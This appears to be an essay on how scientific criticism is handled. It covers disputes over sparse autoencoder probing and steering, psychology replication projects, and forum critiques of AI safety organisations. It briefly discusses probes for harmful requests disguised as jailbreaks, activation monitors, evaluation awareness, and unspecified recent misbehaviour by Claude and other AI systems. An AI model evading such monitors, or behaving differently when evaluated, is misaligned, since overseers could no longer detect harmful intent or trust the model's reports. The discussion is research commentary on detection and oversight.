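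In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved results on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that SAE probes couldn't raise the score just by adding more options to choose from. With plenty of data, they chose the SAE probe on 14 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they did worse than a plain probe when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One SAE feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

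In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a post on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks and tested them on requests disguised with others. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, and retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAE probes to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

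DeepMind's team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team said the probing results alone would not have justified the decision, and also cited negative results from other groups, known defects of SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes.

The three tests are less independent than they look. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was a senior author of the probing study and co-wrote the DeepMind post, and the AxBench team thanked him for advice on selecting features. All three tests also relied mainly on Gemma 2 and DeepMind's SAEs for that model, so a defect in those SAEs could have affected every result. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 with another group's SAEs.

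### How well do features steer?

The dispute over AxBench's steering scores was mostly about facts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had used the wrong features. A feature that responds to a concept in the input often does little to produce it in the output. For example, turning up a feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" over and over, while turning up a different feature produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

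They therefore gave each feature an output score by turning the feature up on a neutral prompt and measuring how much more likely its associated words became. They reported that dropping the features with low scores made SAE steering two to three times better. The table shows their results on the larger Gemma model next to AxBench's.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
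| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning), from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, from AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Much of the improvement came from the rerun rather than the filter. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered score was already well above AxBench's, and the filter raised it by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. They suggested that the difference before filtering came from an unstable grader or from a different sample of instructions, since the AxBench team had not released theirs. The filter also seems to remove a concept along with its feature. If so, the filtered SAEs were tested on an easier set of concepts than the methods they were compared with.

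A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?*, which they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched features to topics using the tags people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way steered Gemma about as well as LoRA on several of the topics they tried, but not as well as prompting. This matching requires labelled data, however, and part of the method's original appeal was that it needed none. When they ran 100 random features with the old labels, they got scores close to AxBench's, unlike Arad and colleagues. The reruns therefore gave different results for how badly unselected features steer.

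Jørgensen and Hansen also wrote that AxBench had used a single steering strength for all features, and presented setting a separate strength for each feature as their own improvement. According to the AxBench paper, the team chose the strength separately for every concept. Either the reply misdescribed the original or the original's code differed from its text. Pre-circulation is meant to catch such discrepancies, and one email to the AxBench team would probably have been enough.

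Both replies weakened AxBench's estimate of how poorly SAEs perform, but its main finding stands because prompting still outperformed SAEs by a wide margin. How to choose features is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that simply taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way.

### What counts as a fair baseline

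A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that researchers should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as tuning their own method, and used Anthropic's October 2024 result to show why.

Their first SAE probes read only the last token of each prompt and beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. Anthropic had instead used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their data sets, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against a baseline that still read only the last token. They could have stopped there and reported a useful niche for SAEs. But they also built a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens matter:

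Score = Σₜ softmax(*x*ₜ·*q*) × (*x*ₜ·*v*)

*x*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*. The learned vector *q* sets how much weight each token gets, and *v* measures how strongly the concept is present at each token. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

Anthropic had max-pooled both SAE features and raw activations before comparing them. This can put raw activations at a disadvantage, because a feature's maximum shows whether a concept occurred somewhere in the prompt, while the maximum of one raw activation may show nothing in particular. A fair comparison gives each method the set-up that suits it. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same problem when deciding whether to test each other's models with identical settings or with the best settings for each.

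It is still uncertain whether a weak baseline explains Anthropic's result. In Anthropic's experiments, max-pooling had also improved results with raw activations, at least on synthetic prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to the bioweapon prompts, so they couldn't test their probe on them. Anthropic had good reason not to publish such prompts, but it could have run the probe itself. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that this type of pooling might help both methods. Nobody is known to have reported the result of such a test.

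A strong baseline can also be irrelevant to the question being studied. Jørgensen and Hansen thought it somewhat unfair to compare steering with prompting, since developers train these models to follow prompts. This objection matters if the aim is to learn whether a feature has the effect its label suggests, but much less to someone who only wants to control a model and can write a prompt.

### What the method is for

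Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed DeepMind's interpretation but not its numbers. In an exchange on X, later copied to the comments under the post, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe handle new jailbreaks. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this objection, writing that they were now less sure whether even an ideal SAE should have won.

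One of the DeepMind authors replied in the comment thread that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a method that misses it is less useful whatever the reason. Marks accepted that some of the evidence counted against SAEs, and that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should change their views substantially. Another DeepMind author described SAEs as closer to a clustering technique than to a way to find a model's "true" concepts, and Marks agreed.

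*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs more broadly. It argues that the negative results came from tasks in which the researcher starts with a concept, such as detecting harmful requests or steering towards a topic, and that SAEs remain promising for tasks in which the researcher hopes to discover the concept.

This only partly answers the critics, because Anthropic's October 2024 post did use SAEs to detect a known concept. The evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery has held up better. DeepMind's team noticed through an SAE feature that their harmless examples included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this difference before training any probes, and pointed out that doing so had helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find mislabeled grammar examples, then showed that an ordinary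 probe could also find them.

That last test is weaker than it sounds, because they ran the ordinary probe after the SAE had shown them what to look for. A fairer test would give separate teams the same flawed data set, with different tools and no hints. Marks mentioned a roughly similar exercise at Anthropic, an "auditing game" for interpretability methods, in which plain semantic search was a good baseline.

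Even the defenders disagreed about what interpretability was for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unforeseen problems. Marks thought more of the value lay in overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody can collect examples that isolate the bad part, such as telling "what I think is true" apart from "what the human thinks is true". A sceptic in the thread asked whether such cases would ever arise in practice if people put enough effort into collecting data, which no benchmark from 2025 could have settled.

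### What helped and what was missing

DeepMind had released both Gemma 2 and a large set of SAEs for it, so critics and defenders could work on the same features. AxBench released its concepts and code, which let two later groups run the same task and show how much its scores depended on the choice of features. Anthropic had not opened its models and SAEs in this way, so outside groups tested SAEs in general rather than repeating Anthropic's experiments.

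Some of the harshest results came from people with a stake in the method, which makes them more convincing than the same results from a rival. DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs and chose a task on which it expected them to do well. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that "we really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results kept vanishing once they found a strong baseline. Publishing a negative result may also hurt such researchers less than one would expect. A moderator of the forum LessWrong promoted DeepMind's post partly because it reported negative results and explained the change of plan that followed.

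DeepMind and Marks had not agreed in advance what a failure would mean. DeepMind had a clear expectation and reported that it was wrong, but Marks had never accepted the test, so they argued afterwards about what the result meant. If they had first written down what a good SAE should be able to do, Marks could have objected before DeepMind ran the experiment, or proposed a task on which a failure would count against SAEs. An adversarial collaboration would have required this, but neither side is known to have suggested one.

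The two sides wrote no joint account, and the replies are hard to find from the originals. A reader of Anthropic's October 2024 post won't learn from it that Kantamneni and colleagues later challenged its baseline. Marks's best arguments are in a comment thread. Some researchers have proposed a conference track for refutations, which would provide a more permanent record of such exchanges.

### The labs' positions in late 2026

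DeepMind's team moved further from its old programme. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment. Engels, who had co-led the probing study at MIT, was by then a co-author. The team also learned from its competitor Anthropic. Nanda began the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by citing Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude as an influence on the change.

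Anthropic kept developing SAEs. In May 2026 its researchers published a note in *Circuits Updates* on predicting which features will steer a model, the problem Arad and colleagues had raised a year earlier. The June issue called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. But Anthropic had also begun training Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, a method that doesn't require a dictionary of features.

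Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more weight to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations. The two labs now have similar priorities, but this doesn't show that the critics persuaded Anthropic. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, which the team has had to investigate, and new models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

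## Psychology: consulting the original authors before a replication

Psychologists commonly show the design of a replication to the original authors before running it, whereas the researchers who argued over sparse autoencoders had no rule about who should see a design in advance. One psychology project came close to testing by experiment whether consulting the original authors changes the result.

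### The Reproducibility Project

In November 2011 a large group of psychologists began repeating published studies to find out how many of the results they could reproduce. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), reported 100 replications by 270 contributors. The original studies all came from three prominent journals in 2008.

Each team chose an article from a small pool, usually took the last experiment in it, and picked one key result to test. The team then asked the original authors for their materials, wrote a protocol (a detailed plan of the method and analysis), and asked those authors and other project members to review it. Authors could object to the choice of result as well as to the method, and if they preferred a different result, the team deferred to them by default. After the review, the team registered the protocol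 publicly and collected data. The teams made the final decisions on the method, so authors could not block a replication by criticising it.

Ninety-seven percent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect halved, from *r* = 0.40 to *r* = 0.20, where *r* is a correlation that equals 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one.

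The Collaboration emphasised that the evidence had weakened even with the original materials and advance reviews. But every team was supposed to consult the original authors, so the project had no comparison group of teams that weren't asked to. Without the reviews, the success rate might have been lower or the same. The project did show that consultation is practical on this scale.

### Kahneman's etiquette and Data Colada's drafts

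While the project was under way, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed in *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014) that replicators should be obliged to consult the original authors. Replicators would send the authors their plan before collecting data, and the authors would be expected to respond promptly. Replicators could reject a suggestion if they explained why, and journal reviewers would see the correspondence. Kahneman argued that a method section rarely contains everything a replicator needs, because details that look irrelevant can change how people behave.

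Critics objected that such a rule gives authors power over the people checking their work. Even without a veto, an author can stall, ask for changes that nobody can afford, or put objections on record to use later if the result is unwelcome. A junior researcher may not dare to overrule a senior one who might review their next paper. The rule also shifts responsibility from the author to the replicator. If a published method leaves out something essential, the author is at fault, but the rule makes the replicator responsible for finding out. A short deadline and open correspondence would limit stalling but wouldn't do much about the difference in power.

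Data Colada's bloggers (Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons), who scrutinise published behavioural research, consult the original authors at a later stage. Their policy is to send a draft post to the people whose work it discusses, ask what they should change before publishing it, and then decide which suggestions to accept. The analysis is finished by then, so an author can point out a misreading or a wrong number but has less power and cannot improve a new experiment. Nobody is known to have counted the mistakes caught this way.

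### The dispute over endorsed protocols

In March 2016, *Science* published a critique of the Reproducibility Project together with a reply from the project's members. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that many of the replications differed too much from the original studies. One replication of a study of Americans' attitudes towards African-Americans had tested Italians instead. Another had replaced a scenario about Israeli military service with one about an American's honeymoon.

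Gilbert and colleagues used the original authors' endorsement of the protocols to measure how faithful the replications were. By their count, 69% of the original authors had endorsed the protocol. Replications with endorsed protocols succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the others. They concluded that poor fidelity had biased the project towards failure, and that its data gave no evidence of a "replication crisis".

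They also tried to estimate how many replications would fail by chance if every original effect were real. They used data from an earlier project in which 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as the "original" and counted how often the other laboratories' results fell inside its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. This happened 65.5% of the time, so they expected more than 34 failures in 100 replications.

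The critique contained at least two factual mistakes. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the project had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the protocols, but the replication teams had judged for themselves whether the authors would, based on whether the design dealt with the concerns the authors had raised. Gilbert and colleagues also described the project's overall success rate of 47% as the share of replications that fell inside the original study's confidence interval, but the Open Science Collaboration had measured the share of original effects that fell inside the replication's interval. The 65.5% benchmark is therefore not directly comparable with the 47%.

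A project member who read a draft would probably have noticed both mistakes. Gilbert's team had been in touch with Brian Nosek, the project's corresponding author, who told them about the 36-laboratory data, but the mistakes still got into print.

The project's members replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that the critique rested on statistical misconceptions and drew causal conclusions from selectively interpreted correlations. They thought the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about psychology but justified neither. Gilbert's team answered online in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, which opened by welcoming the agreement that there were no grounds for pessimism but left out that the project's members had rejected optimism in the same sentence. Publishing the reply alongside the critique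 let readers see both arguments, but it didn't settle what the two sides agreed on.

### Why the correlation is weak evidence for consultation

The gap between 59.7% and 15.4% is large, but both figures come from a project that routinely consulted the original authors. The first is for replications that seemed to satisfy those authors and the second is for replications that did not, so the gap is little evidence of what would have happened without consultation.

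The gap also doesn't show that the authors' objections were right. Authors who privately doubt an old finding have a reason to withhold their endorsement, and Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that such doubts could influence the decision. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 50 of 100 original effects are real, and that a real effect replicates 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, whatever the protocol.

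| | Real effects | False effects | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 46 | 23 | 42.6 of 69 | 62% |
| Not endorsed | 4 | 27 | 5.0 of 31 | 16% |

These rates are close to the ones Gilbert and colleagues reported, even though the quality of the protocol has no effect in the example. The example assumes that authors are good at telling which of their findings are weak, which may be too generous. The real gap could come partly from this kind of sorting and partly from badly designed replications.

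The "unendorsed" group was also mixed. Only 11 cases involved a concern that the original authors had raised before data collection and the final design left unresolved. The rest included cases where the original authors hadn't replied, which isn't evidence that the protocol was bad.

### Many Labs 5

A better test would take replications that the original authors had objected to, revise them to address the objections, and run both versions. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) did this for 10 of the 11 disputed cases, but couldn't recruit enough laboratories for the last one. Only one of the 10 had produced a significant result in the Reproducibility Project.

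For each study, a team rebuilt the old protocol from the project's files. It then wrote a revised protocol that responded to the authors' recorded concerns and submitted it to a journal for peer review before collecting any data. The original authors reviewed the revision if they were willing; otherwise, the editor found other experts. The team kept revising until the editor accepted the plan, and then preregistered it. The team aimed to adopt every change that the experts considered important and that the laboratories had the resources to make.

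Between three and nine laboratories worked on each study, and 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The median sample per study was about 1,280, compared with 76 in the originals. For half of the studies, laboratories randomly assigned participants to the old or the revised protocol. For the other half, the revision made this impossible, for example because it moved the study from the internet to a laboratory. The two organisers drafted the summary report before they knew most of the results, which made it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit them.

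| | Median effect (*r*) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies | .37 | 10 of 10 |
| Reproducibility Project | .11 | 1 of 10 |
| Many Labs 5, old protocol | .04 | 0 of 10 |
| Many Labs 5, revised protocol | .05 | 2 of 10 |

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. The typical effect therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in the original studies, but only about 0.25% with the revised protocols.

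Effects under the revised protocols were larger than those under the old ones by an average of .002 in one analysis and .014 in another, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The higher of the two upper confidence limits was .05. The original effects had exceeded those in the Reproducibility Project by an average of .27, so even an improvement of .05 from expert review would have recovered less than a fifth of that drop.

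Two significant results against none is weak evidence that the revised protocols worked better, because only one of the two effects was significantly larger with the revised protocol than with the old one. It came from the study behind the honeymoon scenario, which tested whether people become more willing to reconcile after a conflict. The new scenario was about a college student whose roommate had told them to move out, and the team had tested it on students first. The effect was still 67% smaller than in the original, and one such difference among ten comparisons could easily arise by chance.

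Gilbert and colleagues had used four of the ten studies as examples of unfaithful replication, so we can compare their complaints with the results.

| Gilbert and colleagues' complaint | Revised protocol | Original *r* | Old protocol *r* | Revised protocol *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italians replaced Americans in a study of racial attitudes | American participants | .35 | .05 | −.16 |
| People who had never been to college imagined a professor calling on them | Undergraduates at elite universities | .19 | −.04 | −.01 |
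| A honeymoon replaced military service | A dispute between roommates | .27 | .02 | .09 |
| Older children had an easier search task on a smaller screen | Three-year-olds with a larger screen | .48 | .01 | .04 |

The effect pointed in the wrong direction with American participants. This counts against the first complaint, which sounds the most convincing because Italians may not share American stereotypes. The plausibility of an explanation for a failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is true.

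Other psychologists couldn't tell in advance which revisions would help. Before the results came in, 31 of them bet on the outcomes in a prediction market. The prices implied a 29% average chance of success with the old protocols and 30% with the revised ones, so the traders evidently didn't expect the revisions to make many more of the findings replicate. Their forecasts had almost no relationship to the actual results, but with so few traders and so few successes to predict, this is weak evidence about expert judgement in general.

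Ebersole and colleagues concluded that their results gave "mixed support at best" to the idea that better designs and larger samples would have made the ten findings replicate. The samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the weak results. Pooling all the data, including the original studies, gave a median effect of .07, and four of the ten effects were statistically significant. Some of the findings may therefore be real but much weaker than first reported.

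### What expert review could still be good for

Many Labs 5 measured what a second, stricter round of review added to replication protocols. The old protocols had already been through the Reproducibility Project's procedure, which used original materials and an informal review by the original authors where they were willing, so the study did not compare consultation with no consultation. A critic who works from a published paper alone could make cruder mistakes, which the original authors might easily correct.

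The choice of studies also limits the conclusion, and it could have biased the result in either direction. These ten replications were the most likely to have serious design faults, which should have given expert review its best chance to help. But if the original authors had objected because their findings were fragile, some of the effects may not exist, in which case no protocol could recover them. Ebersole and colleagues point out that an effect must be replicable under some conditions before anyone can test whether review makes it more replicable.

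Many Labs 5 mainly measured the size of the effect. It wasn't designed to count the defects that reviewers caught, so it can't show how many pre-circulation removes. Reviewers and authors did identify real defects. In one of the earlier replications, participants completed word fragments meant to plant an idea, but the fragments often failed to bring the intended words to mind. The revision replaced them with scrambled sentences, which gave the hypothesis a fairer test even though the effect didn't appear.

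Many Labs 5 also didn't measure whether consultation makes a failed replication harder to dismiss. It plausibly does, because reviewers who approved a design before seeing the data can't easily claim afterwards that it had an obvious flaw. But an author can still say that the reviewers missed something, and Ebersole and colleagues concede that other experts might have given better advice. Testing this would require asking the original authors and other readers what they believed before and after the replication, and comparing replications that had prior approval with ones that didn't.

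Running both versions was a good answer to the worry that authors will use their objections to control a critic. The replicators took the objections seriously without having to accept them, and readers could see how much each change mattered. An AI lab checking a rival's claim could likewise run both its own elicitation and the set-up the rival recommends, which should be far cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. The tiny difference between protocols in Many Labs 5 is no reason for AI researchers to ignore a rival's complaints about elicitation, because elicitation can have large effects on how AI models perform, as it did in Kouremetis's hacking exercises.

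### Replication rates in 2026

Consulting the original authors had become part of the procedure in SCORE, the largest recent replication effort, which the American defence research agency DARPA funded. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. An independent editor managed the review of each replication's design, and the reviewers included at least one original author if any agreed.

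The findings replicated for 55.1% of claims, and for 49.3% of papers when each paper counted equally. A replication counted as successful if its result was statistically significant in the original direction. The median effect was *r* = .25 in the original studies and *r* = .10 in the replications. Across 13 definitions of success, the rate for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so comparing a field's replication rates over time means little unless they use the same definition.

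SCORE also checked robustness in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026). For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts independently re-analysed the original data for one claim. Only 34% of the re-analyses produced nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The results therefore differed much more often in the size of an effect than in its direction. Consulting the original authors about a new experiment would not remove this uncertainty, because competent analysts make different choices with the same data.

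The Reproducibility Project had a 36% success rate, compared with 49% for psychology papers in SCORE. Consulting authors is a poor explanation for the difference, because both projects did it. But the projects drew on different journals and years, and SCORE's replications had larger samples, which makes a real effect easier to detect. SCORE included only 58 psychology papers, so sampling error could account for part of the gap too.

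Within SCORE, Tyner and colleagues found no significant relationship between a paper's year of publication and whether it replicated. Even a clear upward trend would mainly reflect changes in the original papers, since the replicators consulted authors about old and recent papers alike. Consultation could have contributed to such a trend indirectly if researchers took more care because they expected someone to check their work. Several other reforms of the same decade could have contributed too. Aczel and colleagues list preregistration, studies repeated at many sites, and automated checks of published results among these reforms.

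The proportion of journals that require authors to share data has also increased markedly, according to *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, WesternU's summary of SCORE's reproduction study. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that analysts could exactly reproduce about three-quarters of papers when they had the original data and code, but about one in nine when they had to rebuild the data set from its sources. Some of that gap may exist because careful researchers are also more willing to share, but the gap is much larger than any difference Many Labs 5 found between its old and revised protocols.

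## Criticism of AI labs outside journals: drafts sent in advance and a proposed conference track

In psychology, project organisers and journal editors could insist that replicators consult the original authors. Much criticism of alignment research appears on forums and preprint servers, where nobody enforces such a rule and each critic decides whether to share a draft before publishing. In 2023, two anonymous critics of AI safety organisations sent drafts to the first two organisations they wrote about. The changes they later listed give some idea of what sharing drafts caught and missed.

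### Omega's posts on Redwood and Conjecture

The critics, one of them a technical safety researcher, wrote under the name Omega on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Their first post, at the end of March, was about Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received about $21 million since 2021. They argued that it had too few senior researchers and a harsh work culture, and that it had produced too little good research for its funding. Their second post, in June, was about Conjecture, a London start-up with about $10 million from investors. They criticised the quality of its research, questioned its chief executive's trustworthiness, and advised most people against working there.

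Both organisations saw drafts in advance, and a small group of experienced researchers also saw the Conjecture draft. The critics announced the Conjecture post two weeks before publishing it, but they don't appear to have published how long either organisation had its draft.

Redwood's chief executive replied in the comments and shared many of the concerns, calling growing too fast Redwood's most important error and adding that people at its main funder had warned against it. But the chief executive denied that Redwood had neglected earlier research before starting a project that failed, saying the team had read the papers the critics cited and had spoken to experts. An outside adviser to the project took a position between the two, saying that the project had been worth trying but that the team had lost weeks to a problem already familiar from the literature. Redwood knew what its own staff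 had read, so the two sides could have settled much of this over the draft. One reader was surprised that Redwood had seen the post in advance and still left several of its main points unanswered.

Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They said it contained inaccuracies but didn't identify most of them. They asked the critics to rewrite it as questions and offered a public debate. They also objected that they couldn't respond to accusations from private conversations when the critics had withheld the details. They alleged that most of the material came from confidential discussions with funders. The critics denied this, saying that over 90% came from public information and their own impressions. They printed Conjecture's reply in full and declined the debate for lack of time.

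The critics recorded many of their changes. The table shows the main ones.

| Change | Who prompted it | When |
|---|---|---|
| More neutral tone, and a clearer statement that Conjecture's chief executive had admitted an old mistake | Conjecture | Before publication |
| Removal of a private conversation and some figures on Conjecture's growth plans | Conjecture | Before publication |
| Removal of a complaint about Redwood's shared office, because the incident had happened elsewhere | The person who had contributed it | After publication |
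| Correction of a claim that Redwood's main funder had given no other non-profit lab as much; it had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | A reader | After publication |
| Criticism of Redwood's failed project limited to how the team carried it out | The project's adviser | After publication |
| Softer advice about working at Conjecture | Readers | After publication |

Redwood missed the two clearest factual errors, about the office and the OpenAI grant, when it reviewed the draft. Redwood probably couldn't have recognised an anonymous incident, and it had no special knowledge of OpenAI's funding. An organisation is best placed to catch mistakes about itself, so a critic who compares it with others needs other reviewers too.

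The table may still understate what the drafts achieved. The critics thanked Redwood for its corrections without listing them, and readers normally can't see errors that were caught before publication. Critics could fix this by publishing a short log of the corrections they accepted and refused, which would also provide some of the missing evidence on how well sending drafts in advance works.

### What readers disputed

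Many readers thought the Conjecture post was too confident, because much of its section on trustworthiness relied on unnamed sources. Omega answered that the sources were credible but had asked for confidentiality, and accepted that readers might reasonably discount those claims. One reader thought outsiders needed much stronger evidence before telling people where not to work. Another replied that people recommend employers on almost no evidence, so a warning shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. The first reader came to agree that the warning was appropriate, though badly worded. This rare recorded change of mind happened in the open comments, and the draft sent in advance played no part in it.

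The critics had stayed anonymous to protect their careers, and this caused a separate dispute. Another user, in *against anonymous hit pieces*, invoked a "right to face one's accuser" and asked them to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. Without names, readers couldn't rule out a competitor's involvement or give the critics credit for their earlier work. Sending drafts in advance made up for some of this, and one reader with reservations about the posts counted it as strong evidence of good faith.

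The work demanded a lot from volunteers. The Redwood post took at least 50 hours. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, the non-technical author described many weekends of writing, several hours of answering comments in the week of publication, and some distress at the suggestion that they were trying to mislead people. They had chosen reviewers who were likely to disagree, but the commenters knew less of the background and raised different objections. The critics planned to write about Anthropic next, but a reader later regretted that the series had not continued.

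### The case for sending a draft

Jeff Kaufman argued on the EA Forum for sending organisations drafts of criticism before publishing it. An organisation usually knows relevant details that an outsider doesn't. If a critical post takes it by surprise, its staff must either drop other work to answer in a hurry, perhaps over a weekend, or answer carefully after most readers have moved on. With about a week's notice, they can have a reply ready when the post appears. Kaufman thought critics could ignore requests for changes and refuse a delay if the organisation kept asking for one.

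He gave an example of each outcome. One critic sent the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how charities affect wellbeing, a draft critique of its estimate of how much therapy helps a patient's household. The institute published a detailed response at the same time as the critique, which helped outsiders follow a technical dispute. Another post, about a $1.6 million grant by the charity group Founders Pledge, read like an exposé of corruption. Founders Pledge had to answer quickly to keep many readers from drawing a conclusion the poster later agreed was wrong.

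These examples are better evidence for the benefit of a prompt reply than for a reduction in errors. Like Data Colada's bloggers, Kaufman apparently kept no count of the mistakes caught in drafts.

### Objections from other forum users

Some people who disagreed with Kaufman worried that some critiques would never appear. Kaufman conceded that some writers lose the will to publish if they have to wait. Contacting an organisation may be the hardest part for someone who feels that it has tricked or harmed them. One commenter, whose own organisation sometimes attracts critical posts, feared that a norm of contacting organisations first would also give readers an excuse to dismiss any critic who hadn't followed it. This commenter wanted criticism to be easy so that its absence would be somewhat reassuring.

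An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose 20% of organisations have a serious fault, critics expose 60% of those, and nobody makes a false accusation. An organisation that has attracted no criticism then has a 9% chance of having a serious fault (0.08 ÷ 0.88). If having to send a draft deters half of the critics, and the rest expose only 30% of the faulty organisations, the chance rises to 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94).

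Others objected to deferring to the organisation being criticised. One wrote that nobody would expect a dissatisfied customer to clear a complaint with Amazon's press office. Another pointed out that critics often doubt the premise of Kaufman's argument, that they and the organisation want the same thing. An organisation acting in bad faith can use the week to prepare its publicity or damage the critic's reputation.

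Competing AI labs are more like Amazon than like a small charity with friendly critics, because they have press offices, lawyers and a commercial interest in the outcome. Shared goals are therefore a weaker reason to send them drafts in advance. Accuracy is a stronger reason, because labs have more private knowledge that a critic could get wrong, such as which settings a model needs.

### A deadline, and corrections of fact only

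Stricter rules for sending drafts in advance would answer some of these objections. The critic would give the lab a publication date about a week away, ask only for factual corrections, and alone decide what to change.

The fixed date prevents most of the delay. A week is tolerable for criticism of a research programme, but too long for a warning about a dangerous fault in a model already in use. Kaufman made an exception for urgent posts. Limiting the request to facts also saves the critic work. Omega could have asked Conjecture to list the inaccuracies and set aside its complaints about balance. The two sides may still disagree about what counts as a fact. Whether Redwood's researchers had read certain papers is a question of fact, but whether their output was disappointing for the money is a judgement the critic need not negotiate.

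If critics keep control of the text, the lab can't veto the critique or endlessly revise it, as it could under a contract that let it hold back findings. But a lab with a week's warning can still send a lawyer's letter, complain to the critic's employer, or cut off access to its models. Critics who test a lab's model should therefore finish their experiments and save the transcripts before sending the lab anything. Those with good reason to expect retaliation should publish without notice, as Kaufman allowed.

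The objection about publicity still holds almost entirely, because a lab that has time to write a careful reply also has time to brief journalists. A critic could send only the factual claims and the data behind them, without the conclusions. That would give the lab less to campaign against, but its reply to the argument would come later.

The stricter version also does little for claims from confidential sources, because an organisation can't correct a story when the critic has removed every identifying detail. A badly designed experiment is also hard to fix once the draft is finished. If OpenAI had spotted the tool format problem in a draft, Anthropic would still have had to rerun its 2025 tests to fix it. Critics should therefore send the design of an experiment before running it, and send the draft later.

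Expecting critics to send an organisation their drafts in advance could deter them if readers dismiss criticism from those who don't. A critic could state at the top of the post when the organisation received the draft, or why it didn't. Readers could then take the reason into account without dismissing the criticism.

### A conference track for refutations

Even a careful forum post has no permanent link to the work it criticises, and its author gets little professional credit. To remedy this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues called on the main machine learning conferences to create a peer-reviewed "Refutations and Critiques" track in their 2025 paper *Position*. These conferences matter because researchers in the field prefer them to journals.

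They first blame overloaded peer review. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about a tenfold increase in less than a decade. Unpaid reviewers have a few weeks to read papers whose deeper flaws can take much longer to find. Once a paper is accepted, conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove it and no way for others to attach a correction, so its authors decide whether to fix mistakes. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where an author's following can matter more than the evidence.

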